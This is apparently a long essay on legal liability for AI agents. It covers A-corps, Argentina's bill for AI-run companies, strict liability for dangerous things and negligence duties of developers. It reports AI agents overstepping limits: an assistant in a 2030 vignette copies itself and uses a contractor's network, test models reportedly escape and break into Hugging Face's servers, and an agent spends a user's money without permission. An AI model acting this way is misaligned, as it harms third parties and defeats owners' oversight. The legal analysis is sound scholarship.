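A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem they want to solve. A woman lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model, and brings in several small open-source models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the arrangement.

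Applying the law here requires identifying the human being behind the act, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It also requires what they call thick identity, which means identifying the AI systems that share the goals that led to the act, so that a penalty will influence the right ones. In their example, Anna and Betty are twins, and everyone blames Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

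Arbel and colleagues think that holding people responsible for what AI agents do will not be enough. Walmart is liable for some of what its employees do, but the law also needs to deter the employees themselves, who know what they are planning and can easily stop. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent may choose and instruct it carefully but still be unable to check each of its decisions without losing the benefit of having an agent.

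An A-corp would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the company. A public registry records the owner, a unique number and a public key, which lets outsiders check the company's digital signatures.
2. The A-corp becomes a legal person. It can own money and computing power, make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The owner gives an AI manager the private key that produces those signatures. Whoever holds the key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
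4. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One token might allow a system to inspect network settings, and another might allow purchases of up to $100.
5. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the token before it deals with the system. An attempt to spend $150 on the $100 token fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
6. If a signed transaction causes harm, investigators follow the record from the token to the key, the company and its owner. The A-corp cannot escape liability by arguing that one of its AI systems exceeded its authority.
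7. The A-corp pays damages from its assets. Its owner can lose the whole investment but pays more only in certain cases, for example if the owner ordered the harmful act or was negligent in creating the system.

Arbel and colleagues expect a working registry to create significant demand for A-corps, but do not think it would be enough. Accident victims cannot choose to deal only with registered systems, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore propose eventually requiring AI agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials.

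Parts of the scheme already exist. Browsers verify websites' identities with similar signatures billions of times a day. Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions through software, usually on a blockchain. But Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, requires directors to be human.

### Whether AI systems would respond to penalties

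The proposal doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious, because Arbel and colleagues define an agent as anything that behaves as if it were pursuing a reasonably consistent set of goals. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI system cannot run without computing power. If a court takes the A-corp's money, its AI manager will have fewer resources to pursue its goals. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid causing harm, and to share the key only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly will waste their money and close. Those that survive should each behave like a single agent that the law can influence.

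This argument is most plausible for AI systems with long-term goals. A system that has to keep a warehouse stocked for years would be worse off if its company lost a lawsuit, but a judgment two years later cannot affect whether a system books a flight by tonight. The argument is also weak for a single catastrophic act, because the harm would come before any penalty. A related fear is that an AI system would behave well only until it is powerful. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would keep the system's assets where courts can see and confiscate them, and would make lawful behavior more rewarding. That works only while courts can enforce their orders, and Chesterman doubts that they could against a superintelligence.

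Finding the human owner is the stronger half of the proposal because it doesn't depend on any theory about what motivates AI systems. But the signatures only record transactions that an AI system makes openly in the company's name. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not present credentials, and a future agent that hacks a server would have no reason to sign its actions. Records of who paid for its computing power might still lead investigators to the right A-corp, but the investigators would have to work much as they do now.

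On the tool view, an A-corp is a tool with an owner but no human manager. The owner chose to set it running and should answer for choosing or supervising it badly. A supporter of the tool view therefore has more reason to resist limited liability than any other part of the proposal. Arbel and colleagues include it partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

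An A-corp clearly meets one requirement of the agency view, which is to have what French calls an internal decision structure. Its keys and tokens define which acts are the company's more exactly than any organization chart does. List and Pettit also require it to understand what is at stake morally, and behaving as if it had goals does not prove that it understands this. An A-corp could therefore be a sensible target for damages, which are meant to compensate and deter, even if it does not deserve punishment.

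### Argentina's proposal

Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a legal category for companies run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Unlike the A-corp, the original plan did not require a human owner. Milei wrote in the *Financial Times* that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required" (quoted by AI Directory).

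The bill would rewrite a companies law from the 1970s. *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026) describes two new forms of company. An "automated company" could operate entirely through algorithms or AI, without employees for its daily work. It would have to identify itself as automated when it registered, and would be liable with its own assets for damage its AI systems caused. A DAO would follow rules written into software and spread power among its members.

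Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pollio interviewed, sees three problems with this. If the damage exceeds the company's assets, the victim bears the difference. Nobody can disqualify or imprison an algorithm, so the only possible penalty is financial. And the bill protects the company's code from inspection unless a court orders otherwise, so victims would have to sue before they could find out what went wrong. Serdán adds that Argentine criminal law punishes the responsible individuals rather than the company, and an automated company might have no such individuals. That is slightly too broad, because a 2017 law makes companies liable for bribery and some related crimes, but for most offenses prosecutors would still have no one to charge.

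Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, that even the draft's most autonomous company form, modeled on a DAO, needed a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needed a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. That liability would help a supplier whom the founders never paid, but probably not someone whom the company's software injured three years later.

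Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate on June 24 and said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

Later that month the government conceded the central point. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, promised an amendment requiring a responsible human or legal person. The newspaper takes this to mean that a company with no human participation would no longer be possible. But a legal person may be another company. Unless the law requires the chain of responsibility to end with a human being, an automated company could name as its responsible person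 a second company with no money and nobody in charge.

The proposal was still a bill on September 27, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn Argentina into a laboratory of "artificial impunity". El Mostrador's version (2026) adds that Milei had spent that week in New York promising limited liability for AI companies.

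### The case for and against

The proposal to make an AI system a legal person is easy to confuse with the proposal to let AI systems run a company, which would be the legal person. Some people support the first proposal for moral reasons. Brakel reports that the Sentience Institute, a research group, argues that legal rights are an important way to respect any being that can suffer. Chesterman finds no evidence so far that AI systems are conscious. Even if they were, their suffering would be a reason to protect them from mistreatment, but not obviously a reason to let them run a business with limited liability.

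The practical case for companies run by AI is that they give victims an identifiable defendant with assets. In the 2030 story, the householder's neighbors would sue one company instead of having to work out how 17 copies of a model relate to each other. The company's owner would also benefit, because the AI systems could spend only the company's money, not the owner's personal funds.

The main objection is that such a company could let the people who profit from it avoid liability. Brakel imagines a firm that sets up an AI entity, has it take risks the firm would not take itself, and lets it fail when things go wrong. Chesterman makes the same point about the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing.

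Whether this objection succeeds depends on who else remains liable. The pedestrian gains an extra defendant if the manufacturer still has to pay for its own carelessness, but is worse off if the new legal person replaces the manufacturer. Arbel and colleagues intend the A-corp to be an extra defendant, since it would be no defense for an owner who negligently created a harmful system. Chesterman opposes personhood for AI systems at present, but he comes closer to their position by accepting that legislatures could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules.

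Chesterman and Brakel also argue that ordinary companies are different because people can trace a company's decisions to human beings. That is often true, but the release committee example shows that it isn't always. A company may do something that most of the people who made the decision opposed, or that nobody foresaw. The difference is one of degree, and it grows as AI systems make more of the decisions.

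Copying is a more distinctive problem. Brakel points out that someone can duplicate an AI system thousands of times overnight, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless and could flood public debate with protected speech. These are arguments against giving AI systems political rights, which an A-corp would not need, but copying also matters for liability. Suppose an owner divides $10 million equally among 1,000 A-corps, all running the same model. If one of them causes $1 million of damage, the victim can collect only $10,000 unless a court disregards the company's separate legal status. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage owners from splitting assets this way, so the amount of capital required would matter a great deal.

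The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries more about power than about unpaid damages. In a *Financial Times* column that AI Directory summarizes, he warns that companies run by AI could own assets, hire people and donate to political campaigns, and that the threat of prison would not deter them. He compares them to the Dutch East India Company, which came to govern parts of Indonesia for its own benefit. That company had human directors throughout, so human control does not guarantee good behavior, though it does give a government someone to arrest.

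Orts doubts that AI systems should be legal persons, because a corporation consists at least partly of living people, while an AI system is built from what people wrote and made in the past. He would instead make producers and users of AI agents strictly liable, as the common law does with keepers of dangerous animals.

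## How the law treats dangerous things, and whether a company is one

Orts compares AI agents with dangerous animals, borrowing from rules that courts developed for tigers, carts, ships and explosives. Those rules determine what counts as dangerous, who the keeper is, what standard the keeper must meet, and what the authorities may do to the thing itself. They are simple to apply to a tiger. Every tiger counts as dangerous, its keeper is whoever has custody of it, the keeper is liable for a bite even if the cage was good, and the state can take the animal away. The rules are harder to apply to an AI system, and harder still to a company.

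### Objects that paid for a death

From the eleventh century until 1846, English law could punish an object for killing someone. If a jury found that a cart or a horse had caused a death, the owner had to give it or its value to the Crown. Lawyers called the object a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". *Two ways to think about the punishment of corporations* (Alschuler, 2009) describes a case in which a cart overturned while passing a loaded wagon and threw a person in front of the wagon's wheels. The jury declared the cart, the wagon, their loads and the horses deodands.

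In 1397 William Swan drowned in a well in Wigston, England, and the coroner ordered the well destroyed, according to Buiter and Sibert (2020). Juries often softened the rule for owners. If a death was purely accidental, they might set a nominal sum or make the owner forfeit only the part that had struck the victim.

A dead passenger's family could not sue for their loss, so juries in the 1830s and 1840s began to use deodands to penalize railway companies. After a train hit a landslip in 1841 and eight passengers died, a jury set the deodand at £1,000, although an appeal court later threw it out on technical grounds. Lord Campbell, who introduced the bill to abolish deodands, would not give up this deterrent until families had a right to sue. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave families that right. From then on, a railway company owed money to the people it had harmed, but only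 if somebody had been at fault.

American law did not adopt the deodand, but it has a similar rule for ships and other property used in crimes. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Puerto Rico's seizure of a $19,800 yacht from a company that had leased it to customers. The police had found marijuana on board, though Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that, as far as anyone knew, it was one cigarette. The company knew nothing about the drugs, and its lease banned illegal use, but the Court relied on earlier cases that treated a ship as the offender whatever its owner had done. The majority suggested that an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime might keep the property, but this company had not tried to prove that.

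Forfeiture would have an advantage for AI systems, because a court could order a model's removal without deciding what the model intended or which employee was careless. But it does not compensate the victim, because the state keeps the property.

### Animals, vehicles and custody

Most modern rules make the keeper of a dangerous thing pay for the harm it causes and take no action against the thing itself. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm caused by its dangerous nature, which courts judge by the species, not the individual animal. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus*, an English case from 1957, a barking dog upset a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The circus had to pay even though the elephant was well trained. Under the traditional rule for dogs and other domestic animals, the keeper is strictly liable only if they knew that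 the particular animal was unusually dangerous, for example because it had already bitten someone.

Under Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine, a car owner who lends the car to someone must pay if the borrower drives carelessly and injures a third person, even if the owner had good reason to trust the borrower. The doctrine originally covered fire, water and poisons, according to a bill analysis by the Florida House of Representatives (2019), and courts later added cars, golf carts and other machines.

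The operator of a construction loader dropped a tree stump into a trailer while a worker, Anthony Newton, was inside, and the stump severed his finger. In *Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services Corp* (Quince, 2018), Florida's Supreme Court held that the 8,000-pound loader was a dangerous instrumentality, so the company that had leased it out was liable. Florida courts consider whether a machine is a motor vehicle, how often people use it near the public, what special dangers it poses and how heavily the legislature regulates it, but no single factor is decisive.

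No other state goes this far with cars, and Florida's judges conceded in *Rippy v. Shepard* that the doctrine has no precise test of what is dangerous. Lawmakers have also made exceptions. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, federal law already protected rental car companies, and Florida's legislature responded to the loader decision with a bill protecting businesses that lease out such equipment. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the state's Supreme Court limited the doctrine again in 2023. If a state extended the doctrine to AI agents, companies that rent them out would probably ask for the same exception.

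Elsewhere in the United States, a victim can usually rely on negligent entrustment. This rule makes people liable if they hand something to a person who they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. A father who lends his daughter his car is liable under this rule for an accident she has if he could see that she was drunk, but not if she was a sober, experienced driver.

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody, whether or not those things are dangerous. In the *Jand'heur* decision of 1930, about a girl hit by a truck, France's highest civil court held that the keeper of a thing cannot escape liability by proving that he was careful. He has to show that something outside his control caused the accident, such as an event he could neither foresee nor prevent. Custody means use, direction and control, which the owner can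 lose. In 1941 the same court held that the owner of a stolen car was not its keeper when the thief ran someone over.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, lists six factors for judges to weigh. An activity doesn't have to satisfy all six, but one is usually not enough. Courts often begin by asking whether reasonable care could remove the risk. If it could, they usually apply negligence instead.

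The leading case began when a railway tank car leaked between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a freight yard near Chicago. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reported in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987) that about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily and that the railroad sought nearly $1 million from the chemical's maker for the clean-up. The court held the maker strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reversed that ruling on appeal, in an opinion that Sykes (2007) says is standard in torts courses. Posner reasoned that strict liability is unnecessary where people can avoid accidents by being careful. By contrast, an Illinois court held the city of Chicago liable without proof of fault for demolishing a five-story building, according to a summary by the Illinois Courts.

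*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the six factors to an AI tool that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The tool ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. Black patients' care had historically cost less, partly because they had less access to it, so the tool ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. The table compares Henson's assessment with a tentative assessment of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

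| Factor | Henson's health tool | OpenAI's cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes. Patients miss care they need | Yes. Capable models ran without their usual safeguards |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes. Some patients could die | Possibly. The known damage was limited, but the next target could be a hospital |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes. A correction left some of the bias | Doubtful. Better isolation and monitoring might have stopped the escape |
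| The activity is uncommon | No. Such tools cover about 200 million people | Probably. Few companies have models this capable |
| The place is unsuitable | Usually not. The tool is meant for hospitals | Unclear. Distance gives little protection once a model is online |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | No. The tool is very useful when it works | Probably not. Developers need to know what their models can do |

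Henson counts three factors in favor of strict liability and argues that this may be enough. But part of her evidence suggests that negligence would work. After researchers reported the bias, the manufacturer worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A court could therefore ask whether a careful manufacturer would have made that change earlier. Henson also mistakenly treats the remaining 16% as the share of Black patients harmed, and so arrives at nearly 4 million people. The 16% is the share of the original bias that remained, not the share of patients it affected.

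OpenAI's test looks more like blasting than the health tool does, because it is rare and the danger comes from deliberately running a powerful system without protection. A plaintiff would do better to describe the activity this narrowly than to call AI in general abnormally dangerous, since hospitals, banks and schools use AI every day. The argument is again weakest on reasonable care, since negligence covers the escape if it happened because OpenAI ignored warnings.

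### An AI system as a dangerous thing

"AI system" covers both a spam filter and a model that can break into other companies' servers, so one rule for all AI systems would be too broad, as one rule for all animals would be. The law could instead distinguish between models as it does between elephants and dogs. It could treat models with serious hacking abilities as dangerous by kind, like elephants, and treat other models as dangerous once their keeper knows of a particular problem, like dogs. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI could hardly say it did not know that its test models might escape.

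In his CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, Orts proposes keeping strict liability for AI until people have "fully domesticated" it and know that it is beneficial. He also suggests compulsory insurance and a review before public release. But a good safety record is weaker evidence for a model than for a breed of dog, because a developer can release a much more capable version within months, and switching off the safeguards can make a fairly safe model dangerous in an afternoon.

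Orts proposes that producers and users share liability. This departs from animal law, in which someone who sells a tiger and hands it over is no longer its keeper. Sharing liability makes sense when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still monitor it, retrain it or shut it down. It makes less sense when the developer has published the model for anyone to download and has no control over the copies.

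French courts have sometimes divided custody of a thing that can cause harm through a hidden internal fault, such as a gas cylinder that explodes. The maker keeps custody of its structure, and whoever handles it has custody of its use. Under the same division, a developer would be liable for a dangerous tendency that training produced, and an operator for giving an agent a bank password it did not need. The Australian who only asked for a place in a fitness class controlled neither the agent's training nor its access, so he should not count as a keeper.

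Weil likens developing the most advanced AI systems to keeping a tiger, and wants strict liability for it. His main complaint about negligence, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is that courts ask too narrow a question. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had done the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. If the usual tests are not good enough, a developer can pass them all and still leave the victim to bear the loss. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to consider delaying the release.

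Weil and Henson have different views of unpredictability. Henson sees it as a reason for strict liability, because a victim cannot easily prove that a developer should have foreseen what nobody understood. She would revise the six-factor test to account for this and drop the factors about common use and location. Weil would hold developers liable for foreseeable harms that come from the activity's inherent danger. This is closer to the traditional rule, since people who use dynamite know that rocks may fly. A court could meet both concerns by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, OpenAI could foresee that a hacking model might attack an outside company, even if it did not know which one.

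*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, defends strict liability without relying on how large the danger is. It argues that people wrong others when they hand over a task that affects them to something that cannot care about them as a human would. A driver who uses lane assistance still controls the car, so negligence is a fair standard. With a driverless car, nobody is exercising that kind of care, so whoever put it on the road should pay for the harm it causes, even if it is safer on average. The theory has to be extended to cover AI agents, which, unlike dynamite, can notice other people's interests. But an agent can notice those interests without caring about them, as when OpenAI's models worked out whose servers might hold the answers and broke into them.

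The six factors make Calo's doubts about strict liability easy to understand. A judge who thinks AI is useful has a reason under the last factor to prefer negligence. *Just Strict Liability* itself reports that courts have found very few activities abnormally dangerous. Calo told Axios that under negligence, plaintiffs would have to find carelessness in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is difficult while standards are still forming. He still expects negligence to encourage better controls, as it has in computer security.

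Calo's prediction about the courts is probably right, but it does not refute Weil, who is mainly arguing about what courts should do. Weil was still making the case in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026) in February. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that state legislatures could tell courts to apply strict liability to certain kinds of AI harm. Legislatures seem more likely than judges to make that change. Even then, Henson would limit strict liability to injury to people, land or property and exclude purely economic loss, so Hugging Face might recover little of what it spent on investigators.

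### A company as a dangerous thing

In the acrylonitrile case, Posner wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. It is not a property of companies either, so a finding that OpenAI's test was abnormally dangerous would not make OpenAI a dangerous thing.

The rules on animals don't fill this gap. Companies are not dangerous as a class, since most are ordinary businesses such as bakeries and plumbing firms. A legislature could single out companies that build the most capable AI models, but it would be choosing them because of what they do, not because they are companies. The rule for dogs is more promising, because a particular company may have a record of hiding accidents or punishing staff who report them. But a company's record is a less reliable guide to its future behavior than a dog's, because the company may replace its managers and rewrite its procedures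 within a year.

A company's keeper would also be hard to identify. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Deodands and Frankpledges!* compares corporate criminal law to declaring a bus a legal person and then judging its guilt by what the driver was thinking. But a bus has only one driver, while several people may control a company. The French test of use, direction and control would easily pick out the sole owner of a small company as its keeper. At Anthropic, where executives, trustees and founders share control, the test would produce several partial keepers, none of whom controls the company as fully as a driver controls a bus.

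Strict liability would be harsh for these people, since a director could lose her house over a release that she had opposed or that every available test had supported. The tool view does not require strict liability, and negligent entrustment is a closer match. A board that puts a chief executive in charge of dangerous research, knowing that he has ignored safety warnings before, resembles the father who gives his car keys to a drunk. The comparison explains why the board might deserve blame, but courts developed the rule for objects such as cars and guns, and directors' liability depends on other law.

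A company differs from a tiger or a yacht mainly in having people in it. Alschuler argues that blaming a company for a crime makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a Chevrolet, and he shares Hasnas's objection to punishing a whole group. If the law must punish companies, he would rather think of the punishment as frankpledge, a medieval English system that bound men in groups of ten. If a member of one of their households committed a crime and escaped, all ten paid a fine, so each had a reason to watch the others. Alschuler would therefore let a company defend itself by showing that it had a proper system for preventing crime.

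Frankpledge fits an AI company better than the deodand does, because engineers can see one another's shortcuts and report them. It works less well for a cleaner or a small shareholder, who cannot watch the engineers but would still bear part of the fine.

### Licenses, bans and dissolution

A license lets the state control a dangerous thing before it hurts anyone. American nuclear operators need one, and under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 they must also carry insurance. Henson takes this as a model for AI. Weil disagrees because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make the most advanced AI safe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that tort law should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil would still consider requiring approval before release, as for new drugs, if small accidents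 prove too rare to warn developers of large ones.

Weil's objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against licensing in general. Even a regulator that does not know how to make a model harmless can require the developer to monitor it, report escapes and be able to shut it down.

Restrictions on use are narrower. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The agency said that Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The ban covered only that dangerous use, and the pharmacies stayed open.

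Withdrawing a model is the closest modern equivalent of the deodand. In 2021 the same agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading those users. Deletion works best when the developer holds every copy. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, a court can stop the developer from distributing it but cannot recover those copies. Withdrawal also affects innocent operators who built products on the model, much as destroying the well in Wigston affected the neighbors.

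Restraining a whole company is more drastic. In 1988 a federal judge, Robert Doumar, sentenced the Allegheny Bottling Company to three years in prison for price-fixing. He reasoned that imprisonment means restraint, and that the authorities could restrain a company by closing and guarding its plant (Futility Closet, *Crime and Punishment*, 2014). Doumar then suspended the prison term, so the plant stayed open.

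The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a less destructive punishment in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Punish a Corporation* (2017). Courts would force a guilty company to change whatever encouraged the crime or failed to detect it, such as its pay system or internal controls, rather than pay a fine. Shareholders would still bear the cost, but the money would go into improving the company. For an AI company, this could mean giving the safety team power to stop a test. The proposal resembles the court order that California wants against OpenAI.

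Dissolving a company is the legal remedy most like destroying a dangerous animal. American states can ask a court to dissolve a company that has seriously abused its legal powers, but a company can also fail without such an order. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide when prosecutors charged it in March 2002 with obstructing justice. Some of its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Andersen's other clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August.

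In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. Most of its employees had never worked on Enron, and though many found jobs with competitors, they had lost their firm because of what a few colleagues did. Large companies now had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five.

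Closing a leading AI company would also hurt staff and customers who had done nothing wrong, and it might not remove the danger. The models are valuable property, so unless the court ordered them destroyed, whoever wound up the company would probably sell them to pay its creditors, and the buyer would become their keeper.

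## What developers owe to the people their systems may harm

Most people harmed by an AI system gain nothing if a court closes the company that made it. They want compensation, and in the United States they will usually have to sue for negligence to get it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The Trump administration is also relying on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But few precedents show how careful a developer has to be.

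### The four parts of a negligence claim

A claimant has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage of a kind that the law compensates. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks, and a hospital uses it. One night the agent shuts down a server to install an update. The server runs the alarms on an intensive care ward, so no nurse hears an alarm when a patient's oxygen is low, and he suffers brain damage.

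The duty is easy to establish here because anyone who sells such an agent to hospitals can foresee that a mistake might injure patients, even patients who never dealt with the developer. It is harder to establish in cases of misuse. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm at all.

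To prove a breach, the patient has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Such a developer might have tested whether the agent checks what a server does before turning it off, or made the agent ask a technician first. Following the industry's usual practice helps a developer's defense, but a court may still find it negligent. In a 1932 case about two tugboats caught in a storm, a federal appeals court faulted their owner for not providing working radio receivers, even though most tugs did not yet carry them.

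To prove causation, the patient must show that the extra test or question would probably have prevented the injury. If the alarms had failed an hour earlier for another reason, the developer's carelessness made no difference. The injury must also be the kind of harm whose risk made the omission careless.

Brain damage plainly counts as damage. If the shutdown had only cost a nearby pharmacy a day's sales, its owner would probably recover nothing.

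### What a safeguard is worth

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while nobody was aboard. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss it would prevent and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution.

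Suppose a developer is about to test a model that has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a $500 million loss. A better isolated test environment would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 0.4%. This would cut the expected loss from $5 million to $2 million. Because that $3 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, the developer would be negligent to leave it out.

The same comparison shows when a developer may stop adding safeguards. If a second safeguard costs $3 million and reduces the chance of escape from 0.4% to 0.2%, it prevents only $1 million in expected harm. A careful developer can do without it, and if the model escapes anyway, the victims bear the loss.

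In a real case, nobody would know these percentages. The $2 million safeguard is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of escape by more than 0.4 percentage points. The victim's expert might testify that it would have lowered the chance from 1% to 0.4%, which would make the developer negligent, while the developer's expert might testify that the drop would have been from 0.5% to 0.2%, which would not. With so few past escapes to count, a jury could hardly tell which expert is right.

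The figures also matter for causation. If the developer leaves out the first safeguard and the model escapes, there is a 60% chance that the safeguard would have prevented it, which is enough to prove causation in a civil court. Suppose instead that the safeguard costs $1 million and lowers the chance of escape from 1% to 0.6%. It prevents $2 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is still negligent. But it would have prevented only 40% of escapes, so a victim with no other evidence would lose. A developer that knew this could save $1 million by leaving the safeguard out. Detailed logs, if someone kept them, can solve this problem by showing how the model escaped.

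### What strict liability adds

Under strict liability, the developer also pays for accidents that reasonable care does not prevent. The table shows the test's expected cost.

| | Without the $2 million safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from an escape | $5 million | $2 million |
| Total cost, including the safeguard | $5 million | $4 million |
| Developer's cost under negligence | $5 million | $2 million |
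| Developer's cost under strict liability | $5 million | $4 million |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to run the test. If the test is worth $3 million to the developer, then under negligence it will go ahead, gain $1 million and leave other people with an expected loss of $2 million. Under strict liability the developer would have to cover that loss and would lose $1 million overall, so it will cancel the test. Canceling is better if nobody else benefits, because the test costs $4 million in total and is worth only $3 million.

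The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Weil's example of the SUV driver applies it, since no court examines the driver's decision to make the trip. A drawback of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. This matters little for the hospital patient, but more for a business deciding how much of its work to connect to AI agents.

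Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because developers do not receive all the benefits of what they do. Suppose a test is worth $3 million to its developer and $2 million to other companies, which would learn from it how to defend their computers. If the test costs $4 million, it should go ahead. Under strict liability the developer would cancel it, because it would pay the whole cost but receive only $3 million of the benefit. A court applying negligence can consider the benefit to the other companies.

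This objection is strongest for safety research and free releases, where the developer cannot charge most of the people who benefit. It is weaker for an ordinary subscription, since the price captures part of the product's value to customers. A government could also pay for research with wide benefits and still leave the developer strictly liable for accidents.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence covers almost anything a developer might do carelessly. It can apply to a company that lets thieves steal its model, publishes a dangerous model for free, or uses one internally without proper isolation. Liability rules designed for products on sale would not cover many of these cases, including the attack on Hugging Face.

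### Fraud by a machine

However, negligence law rarely protects people against financial loss or emotional distress that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to their property. In a 1931 New York case, *Ultramares v. Touche*, accountants carelessly approved a client's inaccurate accounts. A lender relied on the accounts and lost money, but the accountants were not liable for negligence because they had no contract or other special relationship with the lender.

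The rule makes more sense for accountants than for AI agents. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts talking plausibly about the markets, and somebody who buys shares on its advice loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose carelessly tested AI sales agent cheats a stranger likewise owes the stranger nothing. The same gap could leave an innocent shopper without a remedy if a store's AI security system wrongly locks her in.

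Such losses are plausible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without permission. That user at least had a contract with OpenAI, but a stranger would not have one.

Ramakrishnan would fill the gap with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a human did it. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would go too far. It might make a programming teacher liable when a former student uses what they learned to steal, or a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to.

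He gives several reasons why judges could make this change themselves. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and governments may have held off on regulation partly because of them. Courts have also created new duties before when the law fell too far behind what people think is right, as they did with invasions of privacy.

Hugging Face would have a much stronger claim under this duty. Breaking into a company's servers would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, so it would matter less that most of Hugging Face's loss was investigation and staff time. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, and a judge would have to accept that the duty covers unreleased models that a company loses control of. Ramakrishnan treats losing control of a model much like releasing one.

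### Proving carelessness from a malfunction

Victims will often find carelessness expensive to prove, because the evidence is in the developer's records and takes an expert to interpret. Courts have long eased this problem for obvious accidents by inferring carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the staff had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

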